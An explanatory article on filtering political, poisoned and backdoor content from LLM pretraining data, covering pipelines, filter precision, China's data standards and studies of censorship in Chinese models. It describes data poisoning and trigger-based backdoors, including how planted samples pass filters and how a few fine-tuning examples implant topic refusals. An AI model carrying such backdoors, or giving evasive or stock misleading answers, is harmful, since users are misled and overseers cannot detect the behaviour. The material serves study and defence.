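# Filtering political content, poisoned samples and backdoor samples from language model training data

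## How training data is filtered and how a filter is judged

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. Before training, developers run the collected pages through programs that delete most of them, a process called filtering. The usual aim is to improve quality, because a web crawl contains a lot of spam, empty pages and repeated boilerplate. Some developers also filter by subject. They may remove political writing because a law or company policy requires it, or look for text that an attacker planted to change what the finished model says or does.

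Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, which is much the larger, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn that model into an assistant or an agent, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining a Chinese open model on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then fine-tuning it on 10 million examples. A team can read a fair sample of 10 million examples but not of trillions of tokens, so a program has to filter the pretraining data.

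### From a web page to a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web and holds billions of pages. Developers call the steps between the archive and the corpus the curation pipeline. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the share of documents that each step removed. Those steps can be illustrated with a local newspaper's page about a council vote on a new tram line, which has a menu at the top, advertisements down the side and a dozen readers' comments underneath.

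The first step is text extraction, in which a program removes a web page's code, menu and other clutter and keeps the running text. The program often treats comments as running text, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that most comments survive this step.

Next the developers checked each page's web address against a blocklist of words that mark spam and adult sites, which removed about 1% of the pool. Rules based on counts then removed documents that were too short or too long (40% of the pool), had too many symbols or too few letters (another 22%), or repeated themselves (about 13%). Further rules deleted stray lines such as "items in cart". A small classifier estimated each document's language, and the developers kept only documents that scored above 0.65 for English. After all this, 38.7 billion of the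 252.6 billion documents remained, at a computing cost of about $11,300. The tram report, a few hundred words of plain English, passes all these checks.

Deduplication removed three quarters of what was left. Removing exact copies reduced the corpus to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. If forty newspapers printed the same agency story about the tram, deduplication keeps one copy.

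The next step is the first to assess what kind of text each document contains. A quality classifier, a small model trained on good and bad examples, gives every document a score. The Olmo 3 team used question-and-answer material and chat logs as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, including "Politics". The team then split each topic into twenty quality tiers and chose how much of each to use, dropping the weakest and repeating the best up to seven times. A developer who wanted less political text could take less from that topic, without using a blocklist.

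Some pipelines add a safety stage. Cai and colleagues placed theirs before the quality classifiers. It first applied lists of about 13 million blocked domains and 36,289 blocked words. They kept the word list cautious because blocking by word can remove a lot of harmless text. Two more classifiers then scored the remaining text for toxic language and pornography. Such blocklists usually remove little of the data by volume. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, the address list and the profanity list each removed about 1% of the documents that reached them. An extended address list in *CuraWeb* (2026) removed 5.5%, after exact deduplication had already removed 78%.

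Most of these filters check only the form of a text. Address lists, length limits, repetition counts and deduplication would treat the tram report and a nonsense text of the same shape alike. A word blocklist does check vocabulary, but it can't distinguish an insult from a dictionary entry for that insult. Language identification uses words only to determine the language. The quality, topic and safety classifiers come closest to assessing meaning. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on another pipeline, argues that removing uninformative text typically requires a classifier, because rules alone miss it.

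None of the filtering steps above checks whether a statement is true, and even the quality classifiers don't come very close to doing so. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested what happens to the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds machine-made junk to crawlers. In the pipeline of DCLM, an open corpus whose methods Olmo 3 largely follows, language identification removed 93.9% of the junk, and simple rules about the text's form removed the rest. When the researchers ran DCLM's quality classifier directly on the same junk, it rated 89.7% of it good enough to keep. A classifier responds to whatever features separated its good training examples from its bad ones, and junk can have those features.

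Rules that filter pages by their form also delete useful text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of these rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the tokens in the company's curated maths, code and science pages. The company therefore sorted pages by subject first, then tuned the rules for each subject.

An outsider often can't tell which filters a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to removing harmful text, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to just mentioning a safety policy. Most developers released no scripts for repeating the filtering. The choice of filter makes a large difference to how much text is removed. On the same sample of web pages, one word list removed 2.3% of the sentences that named Western men, the largest group in the sample,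 while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed 0.11%.

### Three kinds of unwanted text

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "poisoning" for any attack on a machine-learning system at the training stage. With language models this usually means data poisoning, in which someone plants samples in the training data to change the trained model's behaviour. A backdoor is a special case, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase or other feature. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the model has to behave normally without the trigger, or ordinary testing would expose the attack.

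Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines as the number of malicious results divided by the number of requests that contain the trigger.

The report on the council vote is political text. Such text is common on the web, and a filter can find most of it by looking for words like "council", "vote" and "party" and, often, by checking the site's address. It is harder to decide what counts as political. Two careful people will disagree about texts that might be political, such as a history of the tram company or a profile of an architect who once stood for mayor.

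Now suppose that one of the comments under the report gives the wrong opening year for the city's old tram depot, 1931 instead of 1951, and that the same person has left this claim under hundreds of other articles. This planted false claim is written in ordinary prose and appears where comments normally do, so only a reader who checks the date would object to it. In a simulated crawl, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with planted ones and found no significant effect on extraction or quality filtering.

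A harmless backdoor sample might be a recipe page where a made-up word comes just before a rhyming passage. A model trained on enough such pages could answer in rhyme whenever a user typed that word, and in plain prose otherwise. Samples like this are rare in a corpus because an attacker needs few of them, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't search for it. NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned samples looking different from the rest. Some filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage, to look for oddities such as a made-up word. An everyday phrase used as a trigger would not stand out in this way.

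### Recall, precision and false positives

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that it removes by mistake. Precision is the share of removed documents that really were unwanted, and unlike the other two it depends on how common the unwanted text is. Write *p* for the unwanted share of the corpus, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. The formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events in general, is then

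$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot r}{p \cdot r + (1-p) \cdot f}$$

Even a filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can remove mostly clean documents when poisoned ones are rare. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into a pretrained model. If a corpus of 100 million documents contained that many, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 247 of them, but it would also discard 1% of the clean documents, or about one million. Roughly one in every 4,000 documents it removed would be poisoned.

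Raising recall to 100% would catch the last two or three poisoned documents, but the filter would still remove a million clean ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would save 990,000 of those clean documents. When unwanted text is this rare, nearly everything a filter removes is a false positive, so how much text is lost depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

For comparison, the table also includes political text, at an assumed 5% of the corpus, and figures from a working filter that Reflection AI built to find pages where its text-recognition software had got stuck repeating the same text.

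| Unwanted documents in 100 million | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | Clean documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned | 99% | 1% | about 247 | about 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| 250 poisoned | 99% | 0.01% | about 247 | about 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 250 poisoned (Reflection AI's rates) | 92% | 0.06% | 230 | about 60,000 | 0.4% |
| 5 million political | 99% | 1% | 4,950,000 | 950,000 | 84% |

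Reflection AI's filter reached a precision of 89.5% on its own task, where its three figures together imply that about one page in 180 had the fault. If a fault occurred only once in 400,000 documents, a filter with the same error rates would have a precision below 0.5%.

Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which twenty belong to break-ins. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that misses 30% of the break-ins still has 58% real alarms, only a small drop for such a large loss of recall.

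Axelsson was concerned with a security officer who has to investigate every alarm. The analogy is weaker for a developer, who can delete the flagged documents without reading them. Olmo 3's rules and deduplication had already discarded 96% of the pool, and losing another 1% would matter little if the lost documents were a random sample. But a filter tends to err on text that resembles its target, so the million lost documents could include most of what the corpus holds on some narrow subject. People could prevent this by checking the flagged documents first, but they would have to read about 4,000 for each one that was correctly flagged.

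Studies of detectors often report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned sample above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision, the AUROC doesn't depend on how rare poison is, a contrast that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces through earlier work on classifier evaluation. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates the effect of rarity on precision with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If one essay in a hundred is AI-written, 10,000 essays yield 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, a precision of about 16%. If half are AI-written, the precision is 95%. Test sets for poison detectors can easily be half poison, a share that no training corpus reaches.

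### Ways to test a filter

The easiest test is to run the filter on documents that people have already labelled and count its errors. This is harder when the fault is rare, because a random sample will contain almost no examples of it. Reflection AI therefore sampled more of the pages likely to have the fault, then weighted the results to match the corpus's real proportions. For poisoned text, the labelled examples are ones that the researchers wrote or already knew about, so high recall on them is weak evidence that the filter would catch a different kind of attack.

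Labels also don't measure a filter's effect on the model. To measure that, a developer has to train at least two models on data that differ only in the filtering, and compare them. Reflection AI tested quality classifiers both ways. On a small hand-picked set of clear cases, its own classifier had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.65 for DCLM's. The company then trained models of several sizes on the same English web corpus, using each classifier in turn to choose which documents to repeat. It found its own classifier about 1.35 times as compute-efficient on general web text. Its classifier did better on both tests, but Reflection AI warns that agreement with human judgement doesn't necessarily predict the result of retraining.

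Retraining can also measure the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues mixed known amounts of planted text into pretraining data and checked whether the resulting models favoured the claims in it. But retraining is expensive, and their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 501 billion for Reflection AI's Beam. Results from the smaller model may not hold for the larger one.

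A tester can also attack the retrained model. To test for a backdoor, the tester gives the model inputs containing the trigger and measures the attack success rate. To test the removal of a filtered-out subject, the tester fine-tunes the model on the missing material and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The attack should be suited to the defence. NIST cites Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by designing attacks for those defences, and who urge others to test new defences the same way.

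The result can depend heavily on which attack the tester picks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined a set of models that differed in how much harmful material their developers had filtered out. The researchers could change which model relearned the material more slowly by rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs or removing any more documents. The finding covers only those models and one training budget, but it makes slow relearning under a single attack weak evidence that the filtering protected the model.

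## China's national standard for training data

Most developers decide for themselves which filters to use and how well those filters have to work, but in China a national standard covers both. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually cited by its number, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an English translation in 2026.

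### What a developer has to remove

The first rule requires a developer to check a random sample of a source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect anything from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and may not train on the source if it exceeds the same 5% limit. The developer can check samples manually, with keyword searches or with classifiers. The standard sets no minimum sample size.

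A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. The 5% limit excludes any site devoted to banned material if each site counts as a source, but such a site can be included as part of an open dataset that counts as one source, provided the dataset's average stays under 5%. A companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, seems to push developers towards counting whole datasets as sources. It requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type (text in one language, for example), so each type can have at most 100 sources. A web crawl covers far more sites than that, so a developer would have to count many of them as a single source.

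The second rule applies to all training data, whatever its source. The developer has to filter it before training, by methods such as keywords, classification models and manual spot checks.

An appendix lists 29 types of risk, in four groups, that count as illegal and unhealthy. The first group has eight types, including the political ones: "Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system", endangering national security or "harming the national image", and separatism or "undermining national unity and social stability". It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that Chinese law prohibits. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other two cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights, such as defamation.

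Some of these types are much easier to recognise than others. An article about the council's vote on a tram line would not fall under any of them. If the newspaper then reported that a builder had bribed officials to win the tram contract, one reviewer might decide that the article harmed the national image, while another might consider it an ordinary crime story.

A second appendix describes the keyword library. It should hold at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer decides how to allocate the other 7,500. The library needs no keywords for the commercial and personal-rights groups, presumably because copyright-infringing text has no special vocabulary. Classifiers should cover these groups too. The blocked-word list that Cai and colleagues described was more than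 three times as long as the 10,000-keyword minimum.

Under the standard, developers should update the keyword library at least once a week. Weekly updates suit a running service, which also has to screen what users type. They help less with pretraining data, because a corpus filtered in March will still contain the words added to the library in April.

### Text about China that the model still needs

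The standard's tests of the finished model discourage developers from deleting everything that touches on Chinese politics, which would be the simplest way to meet these rules. A developer should write at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The assessor puts at least 300 of them to the model, which may refuse no more than 5%. A separate set of at least 500 questions covers the political and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those asked.

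These two tests measure only refusal, but another test checks the content of answers, and at least 90% of them must be free of the listed risks. A model therefore has to discuss China's history and government in an acceptable way, and it needs training text on those subjects to learn how. The filter has to separate acceptable from unacceptable treatments of the same subject. Keywords are poorly suited to this because an official history and a banned one will mention mostly the same people and events.

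The standard also requires developers who need foreign data to combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, but it gives no ratio. The assessor checks for this mixture within each batch. CSET's translators explain that "foreign" means anything from outside the borders of mainland China, so text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign.

### What the samples can find

People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of the data using keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

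A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common content well. If a share *p* of the corpus is unwanted and people read *n* items, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 4% and *n* at 4,000, this comes to about 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall within 0.6 points of the true value. The size of the corpus has almost no effect on this accuracy. The table shows how often corpora with different amounts of unwanted text would pass, assuming the readers make no mistakes.

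| Unwanted share of the corpus | Expected number in 4,000 items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | about half |
| 4.5% | 180 | about 7% |
| 5% | 200 | about 0.2% |
| 250 documents in 100 million | 0.01 | practically certain |

Readers do make mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that kind of error.

The last row shows what happens with poisoned data. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one is

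$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^{4000} \approx 1\%$$

People would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, and they would also have to recognise it. Even if they did, the corpus would still pass, because the document would count as one bad item and the test tolerates 160 in 4,000.

The software check covers far more text. A tenth of that corpus is 10 million documents, which would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. But the tools check for the listed risks, and a recipe page that teaches a model to rhyme after a made-up word contains none of them. The wrong opening year for the tram depot is false but hardly harmful, so it would probably pass too. The 5% limit on sources wouldn't exclude the depot comments either, because they make up a tiny fraction of any newspaper's site.

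The software check also has a weakness with political text. If a developer uses the same keyword library to filter the corpus and to check it, the check will find almost nothing, however much the library misses. The 4,000 items that people read are better evidence, at least where the readers judge the text for themselves.

The standard is much stricter with the small datasets that people label by hand. At least one reviewer has to approve every example labelled for safety training. For other labelled data, the developer has to check a sample of each batch and discard the whole batch if the sample contains illegal and unhealthy information. These rules are practical for thousands of examples but not for a pretraining corpus.

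### The clauses on backdoors and poisoned data

GB/T 45654 covers backdoors in its chapter on the model, separately from the rules on data. Developers must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or by machine unlearning, which is an attempt to remove something a trained model has learned. The assessor reads the technical plans and training records to check that the developer has a detection method and has used it. Because the clause doesn't specify a method or a maximum attack success rate, a developer could comply by running a weak test, finding nothing and filing the record.

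The first version of the companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), was a draft that listed data poisoning as a risk but included no test for poisoned samples. Assessors were to check processing records, system logs, access controls, encryption, backups, monitoring and emergency plans. Such measures can stop an intruder from altering a stored dataset, but they don't protect against web pages that someone poisoned before a crawler copied them.

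The State Administration for Market Regulation's final version of 2025 goes further, recommending that developers test their data for poisoning and repair or filter out what they find. The clause covers attackers who add a large amount of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse overall. It also covers those who add some samples with particular features to make the model give wrong outputs for particular inputs, which is close to a backdoor. But the clause uses "should" (宜) rather than "shall" (应), the word used for the standard's firm duties. The assessor checks the system logs for signs that the developer identified and handled poisoned data, but the result is an optional item. A developer can therefore meet GB/T 45652 without looking for poisoned data.

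Two firm requirements in the same document could still help. Developers must assess the data's authenticity, a word that in Chinese can also mean truthfulness, although the standard doesn't explain how. They must also record the web address of every sample taken from a website, and keep training batches separate and labeled. Once somebody has found a poisoned page, the developer can look up all other samples from that address and see which batches contained them. This works best when an attacker uses a few sites of their own. The addresses for the depot comments would lead to hundreds of ordinary newspaper articles, and the required records don't include who wrote the comments.

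### How the rules changed between 2023 and 2025

The sampling test is older than the national standard. TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published a first version in October 2023. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) already included the 4,000 items, the two pass marks and the 10,000 keywords. Developers had to keep a blacklist of sources and add any source that went over 5%. They also had to match foreign data with domestic data. The condition that this applied only if they needed foreign data came later.

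TC260 published the finished technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. It replaced the blacklist with the two checks, before and after collection. It also changed the minimum sizes for the keyword library from "shall" to "should", so a developer who missed them could still pass the overall assessment. Both versions banned training on information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires websites to block. The 2024 document extended this ban to information blocked under policy documents. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes this category as vaguer. Both versions also restricted the use of foundation models (large general-purpose models) that had not been filed with the regulator.

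Neither ban appears in the national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), released that May, had already omitted both. It also moved the sampling tests and keyword numbers from the main text to an appendix "for reference", where they remain in the final version. The draft mentioned backdoors only in a list of attacks to watch for in users' inputs. The final version added a duty to inspect the model itself.

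The list of political risks and the numbers hardly changed over this period. The main change was in how binding the numbers are, though this change isn't entirely consistent, since GB/T 45652 keeps the 4,000-item test and both pass marks in its main text.

### Legal force

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, not mandatory. This standard's practical force comes from the rules for launching a public service. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which prohibit largely the same political content as the standard's first group of risks. The measures also require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, but Geopolitechs pointed out that they left the procedure and criteria unclear.

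TC260-003 filled that gap. Developers were to assess themselves against it, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report when they filed their service with the regulator. At least three people in charge had to sign a self-assessment, though one person could sign in two roles. Geopolitechs described the document as legally unenforceable but, in practice, the only detailed guide to what regulators wanted. GB/T 45654 took over this role, and its introduction lists supporting filing and registration as one of its purposes. Ignoring the 96% pass mark is not in itself illegal, but a developer who does so may find it hard to get a service through filing.

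CSET's translators question how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. They cite no cases in which the standard was or wasn't enforced. The design of the tests lends their doubt some support, since many tests consist of reading the developer's own records and GB/T 45652 explicitly allows self-assessment.

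Since July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), have legally required providers of AI companions that imitate a human personality to clean and label their training data and to prevent poisoning and tampering. The measures set no test for poisoned data. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider who refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if somebody's life or health is harmed.

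The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe a method either. The Chinese standard focuses on public chatbots, whereas a general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. An amendment has postponed the EU's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

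## Political filtering in Chinese models

China's national standard specifies what developers should filter. The main public record of what they do filter is their technical reports, most of which cover this in a sentence or two. Of four reports published between 2023 and 2025, two list politics among the content removed by the pretraining filter, and none states how much political text was removed.

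### What developers say they remove

China Mobile, a telecoms company, is the most explicit about filtering political content. *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng et al., 2025) describes how the company prepared data for a model with 35 billion parameters. Programs first put every document into a common format and identify its language. A cleaning stage then strips out emoji and garbled characters, converts between traditional and simplified Chinese, and removes bad material from documents, paragraphs and sentences. Finally, one model estimates the intended readership, another grades quality, and a safety model removes material related to "pornography, politics, illegality, advertising, etc." The company also applies a threshold for sensitive words.

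China Mobile's filter probably doesn't delete everything about politics, such as the newspaper report about the council's tram vote, because Feng and colleagues also label the documents they keep, and one of their example labels is "[News][Politics]". Other labels record a document's source and its safety risk. The researchers give a "political criticism website" as an example of a source that may be biased, and they hope the model will learn to associate such sources with risk. Labels like these let a developer keep a text while discouraging the model from adopting its views.

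The other company to name politics is 01.AI, in *Yi* (2024), its report on a family of open models. Its developers found that blocklists and rules missed a lot of harmful material on Chinese pages, where pornography and gambling are especially common, so they added four scoring models. Three flag text that is hard to predict, unlike Wikipedia in quality, or incoherent. The fourth, a "safety scorer", removes violence, pornography and "political propaganda". Propaganda is a narrower target than politics, but what counts as propaganda depends heavily on who labels the examples. The scorer could remove a dissident's leaflet, a party newspaper's editorial, or both, and 01.AI doesn't describe the examples it used. The report later returns to pretraining safety and lists private data and sexual, violent and extremist content, but not politics.

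In the InternLM2 Technical Report, Cai and colleagues don't mention politics. They trained their toxicity classifier on a public collection of toxic comments, and their pornography classifier on pages they had labelled with Perspective. Neither classifier was trained to recognize political text, so if the team removed any, it must have done so mainly through its lists of blocked domains and words.

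YAYI 2, a model from the company Beijing Wenge and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was filtered in a similar way. Its developers first scanned for sensitive words, then used a classifier trained on pornography, violence, discrimination, hate speech, threats to personal safety and illegal content (Luo, Kong and colleagues, *YAYI 2*, 2023). Both the word list and the "illegal content" category could cover banned political writing. The whole pipeline, including deduplication, reduced the data from 240 terabytes to 10.6. The developers added medical texts to the classifier's training data to keep it from flagging medical writing as indecent, but they mention no similar step for history or news.

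Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's summary of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. According to the summary, the developer Baichuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and set strict standards for web crawling. The regulator also credits other companies with better blocking of politically sensitive content. The summary doesn't list the data sources that Baichuan dropped.

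### Whether DeepSeek's refusals come from the pretraining data

A model can fail to discuss a subject because a filter removed it from the pretraining data or because post-training taught the model to avoid it. Luo and colleagues did both, filtering their corpus and fine-tuning the model on examples in which it apologises and declines to answer questions that conflict with laws or policies.

The best evidence on which of the two matters more comes from R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) noticed in *R1dacted* that it skipped the reasoning on some Chinese political questions. It then gave a stock answer praising China's position or, less often, simply refused to answer.

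The researchers needed questions that R1 avoids for political reasons and not because they are dangerous. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. The researchers instead drew 96 sensitive categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept only those that R1 censored. R1 gave stock answers to 97.3% of the remaining 10,030 prompts and refused the other 2.7%.

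The researchers then tested DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, on the same prompts. V3 gave stock answers to 1,296 of them (12.9%) and refused 48 (0.5%). DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's pretrained base, so both models learned from the same pretraining data. A filter on that data can't explain why V3 responds normally to almost 87% of the questions that R1 avoids, so most of the difference must have arisen after pretraining.

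The comparison exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3. R1's rate is 100% only because the researchers dropped every prompt it answered, and they didn't look for questions that V3 avoids and R1 answers. But when they generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, without selecting them this way, R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories. They didn't test V3 on these questions.

These prompts are also likely to miss gaps in the pretraining data. If a filter had removed every mention of some protest, R1 would probably not recognise the protest as sensitive. It would give a vague or mistaken answer, which the researchers wouldn't count as censorship, so they would drop the question from the set. The 10,030 prompts therefore mostly cover subjects that R1 recognises and avoids.

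For those subjects, the facts do seem to be in the model. When Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to start reasoning, it answered 97.86% of the prompts in full. They hadn't retrained it, so any correct facts it gave that weren't in the prompt must already have been in its weights.

Perplexity, an American search company, removed the refusals by further training. According to Naseh and colleagues, it identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The retrained model, R1 1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts and kept R1's scores on reasoning tests. This result is weaker evidence about the original weights, because the retraining may have taught the model new facts as well as removing its refusals.

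GPT-4.1 compared the two sets of answers and judged the original R1's more factual for 58% of the prompts and R1 1776's for 42%. In one case, according to the judge, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. These are preferences between two answers, so they don't show how often either model was right. Still, if Perplexity's training had supplied the facts, the judge should have preferred R1 1776's answers for most prompts.

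Naseh and colleagues also showed how little post-training data can produce this behaviour. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus R1's stock answers to a few questions about Taiwan. With 30 added examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when every example used the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. Here the topic works much like a backdoor trigger, except that a developer may have chosen it deliberately.

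*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides further support with a test that doesn't depend on what a model knows. The researchers gave models passages from Wikipedia and asked them to repeat the text. DeepSeek often refused when the passage concerned one of 20 subjects that are heavily censored in China, while OpenAI's models did not. A gap in the pretraining data can't explain a refusal to repeat text that the user has just supplied. However, the researchers used DeepSeek's online service, so a separate output filter could be responsible for some of the refusals.

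### Chinese and American models compared

Pan and Xu tested a wider range of models, putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

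Some models gave entirely wrong answers. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models the researchers scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. That looks more like missing knowledge than a trained refusal. Pan and Xu accept that sparse training data can cause such errors, though blocking can also cause them.

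Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government rules. Chinese models may have learned from a Chinese web with gaps left by decades of censorship. If so, they argued, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Different customers, less computing power or weaker engineering might also matter, but these should affect harmless questions as well. On the 30 least sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

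These tests make it likely that companies restrict their models on purpose, but they don't identify the stage at which this happens. Filtering political text out of both the Chinese and the English parts of a corpus would also produce similar gaps in both languages and leave harmless subjects unaffected. Comparing R1 with V3 answers much of this question for DeepSeek, but there is no equivalent comparison for Baichuan or Ernie Bot.

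ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and the version Pan and Xu tested came out before China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This may be a further sign that regulation increases refusals, but the researchers point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. They describe their study as observational and don't claim that regulation caused the refusals.

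### Censored encyclopedias as training data

A developer can also end up with politically filtered data without running a political filter, if the source was already censored. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) studies this using Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. China blocks Wikipedia, and Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia in 2019. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive pages.

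The researchers compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. They took two existing sets, which other researchers had made with the same algorithm, one from each encyclopedia. For a word *t* such as "election", they measured how much closer it lay to a set of positive words *A* than to a set of negative words *B*:

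$$s(t,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in A}\cos(t,p)-\operatorname{mean}_{q\in B}\cos(t,q)$$

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, and it is higher for words used in similar ways. The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike portrayed the subject more negatively than Wikipedia did. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

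| Subject | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General words of praise against general words of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

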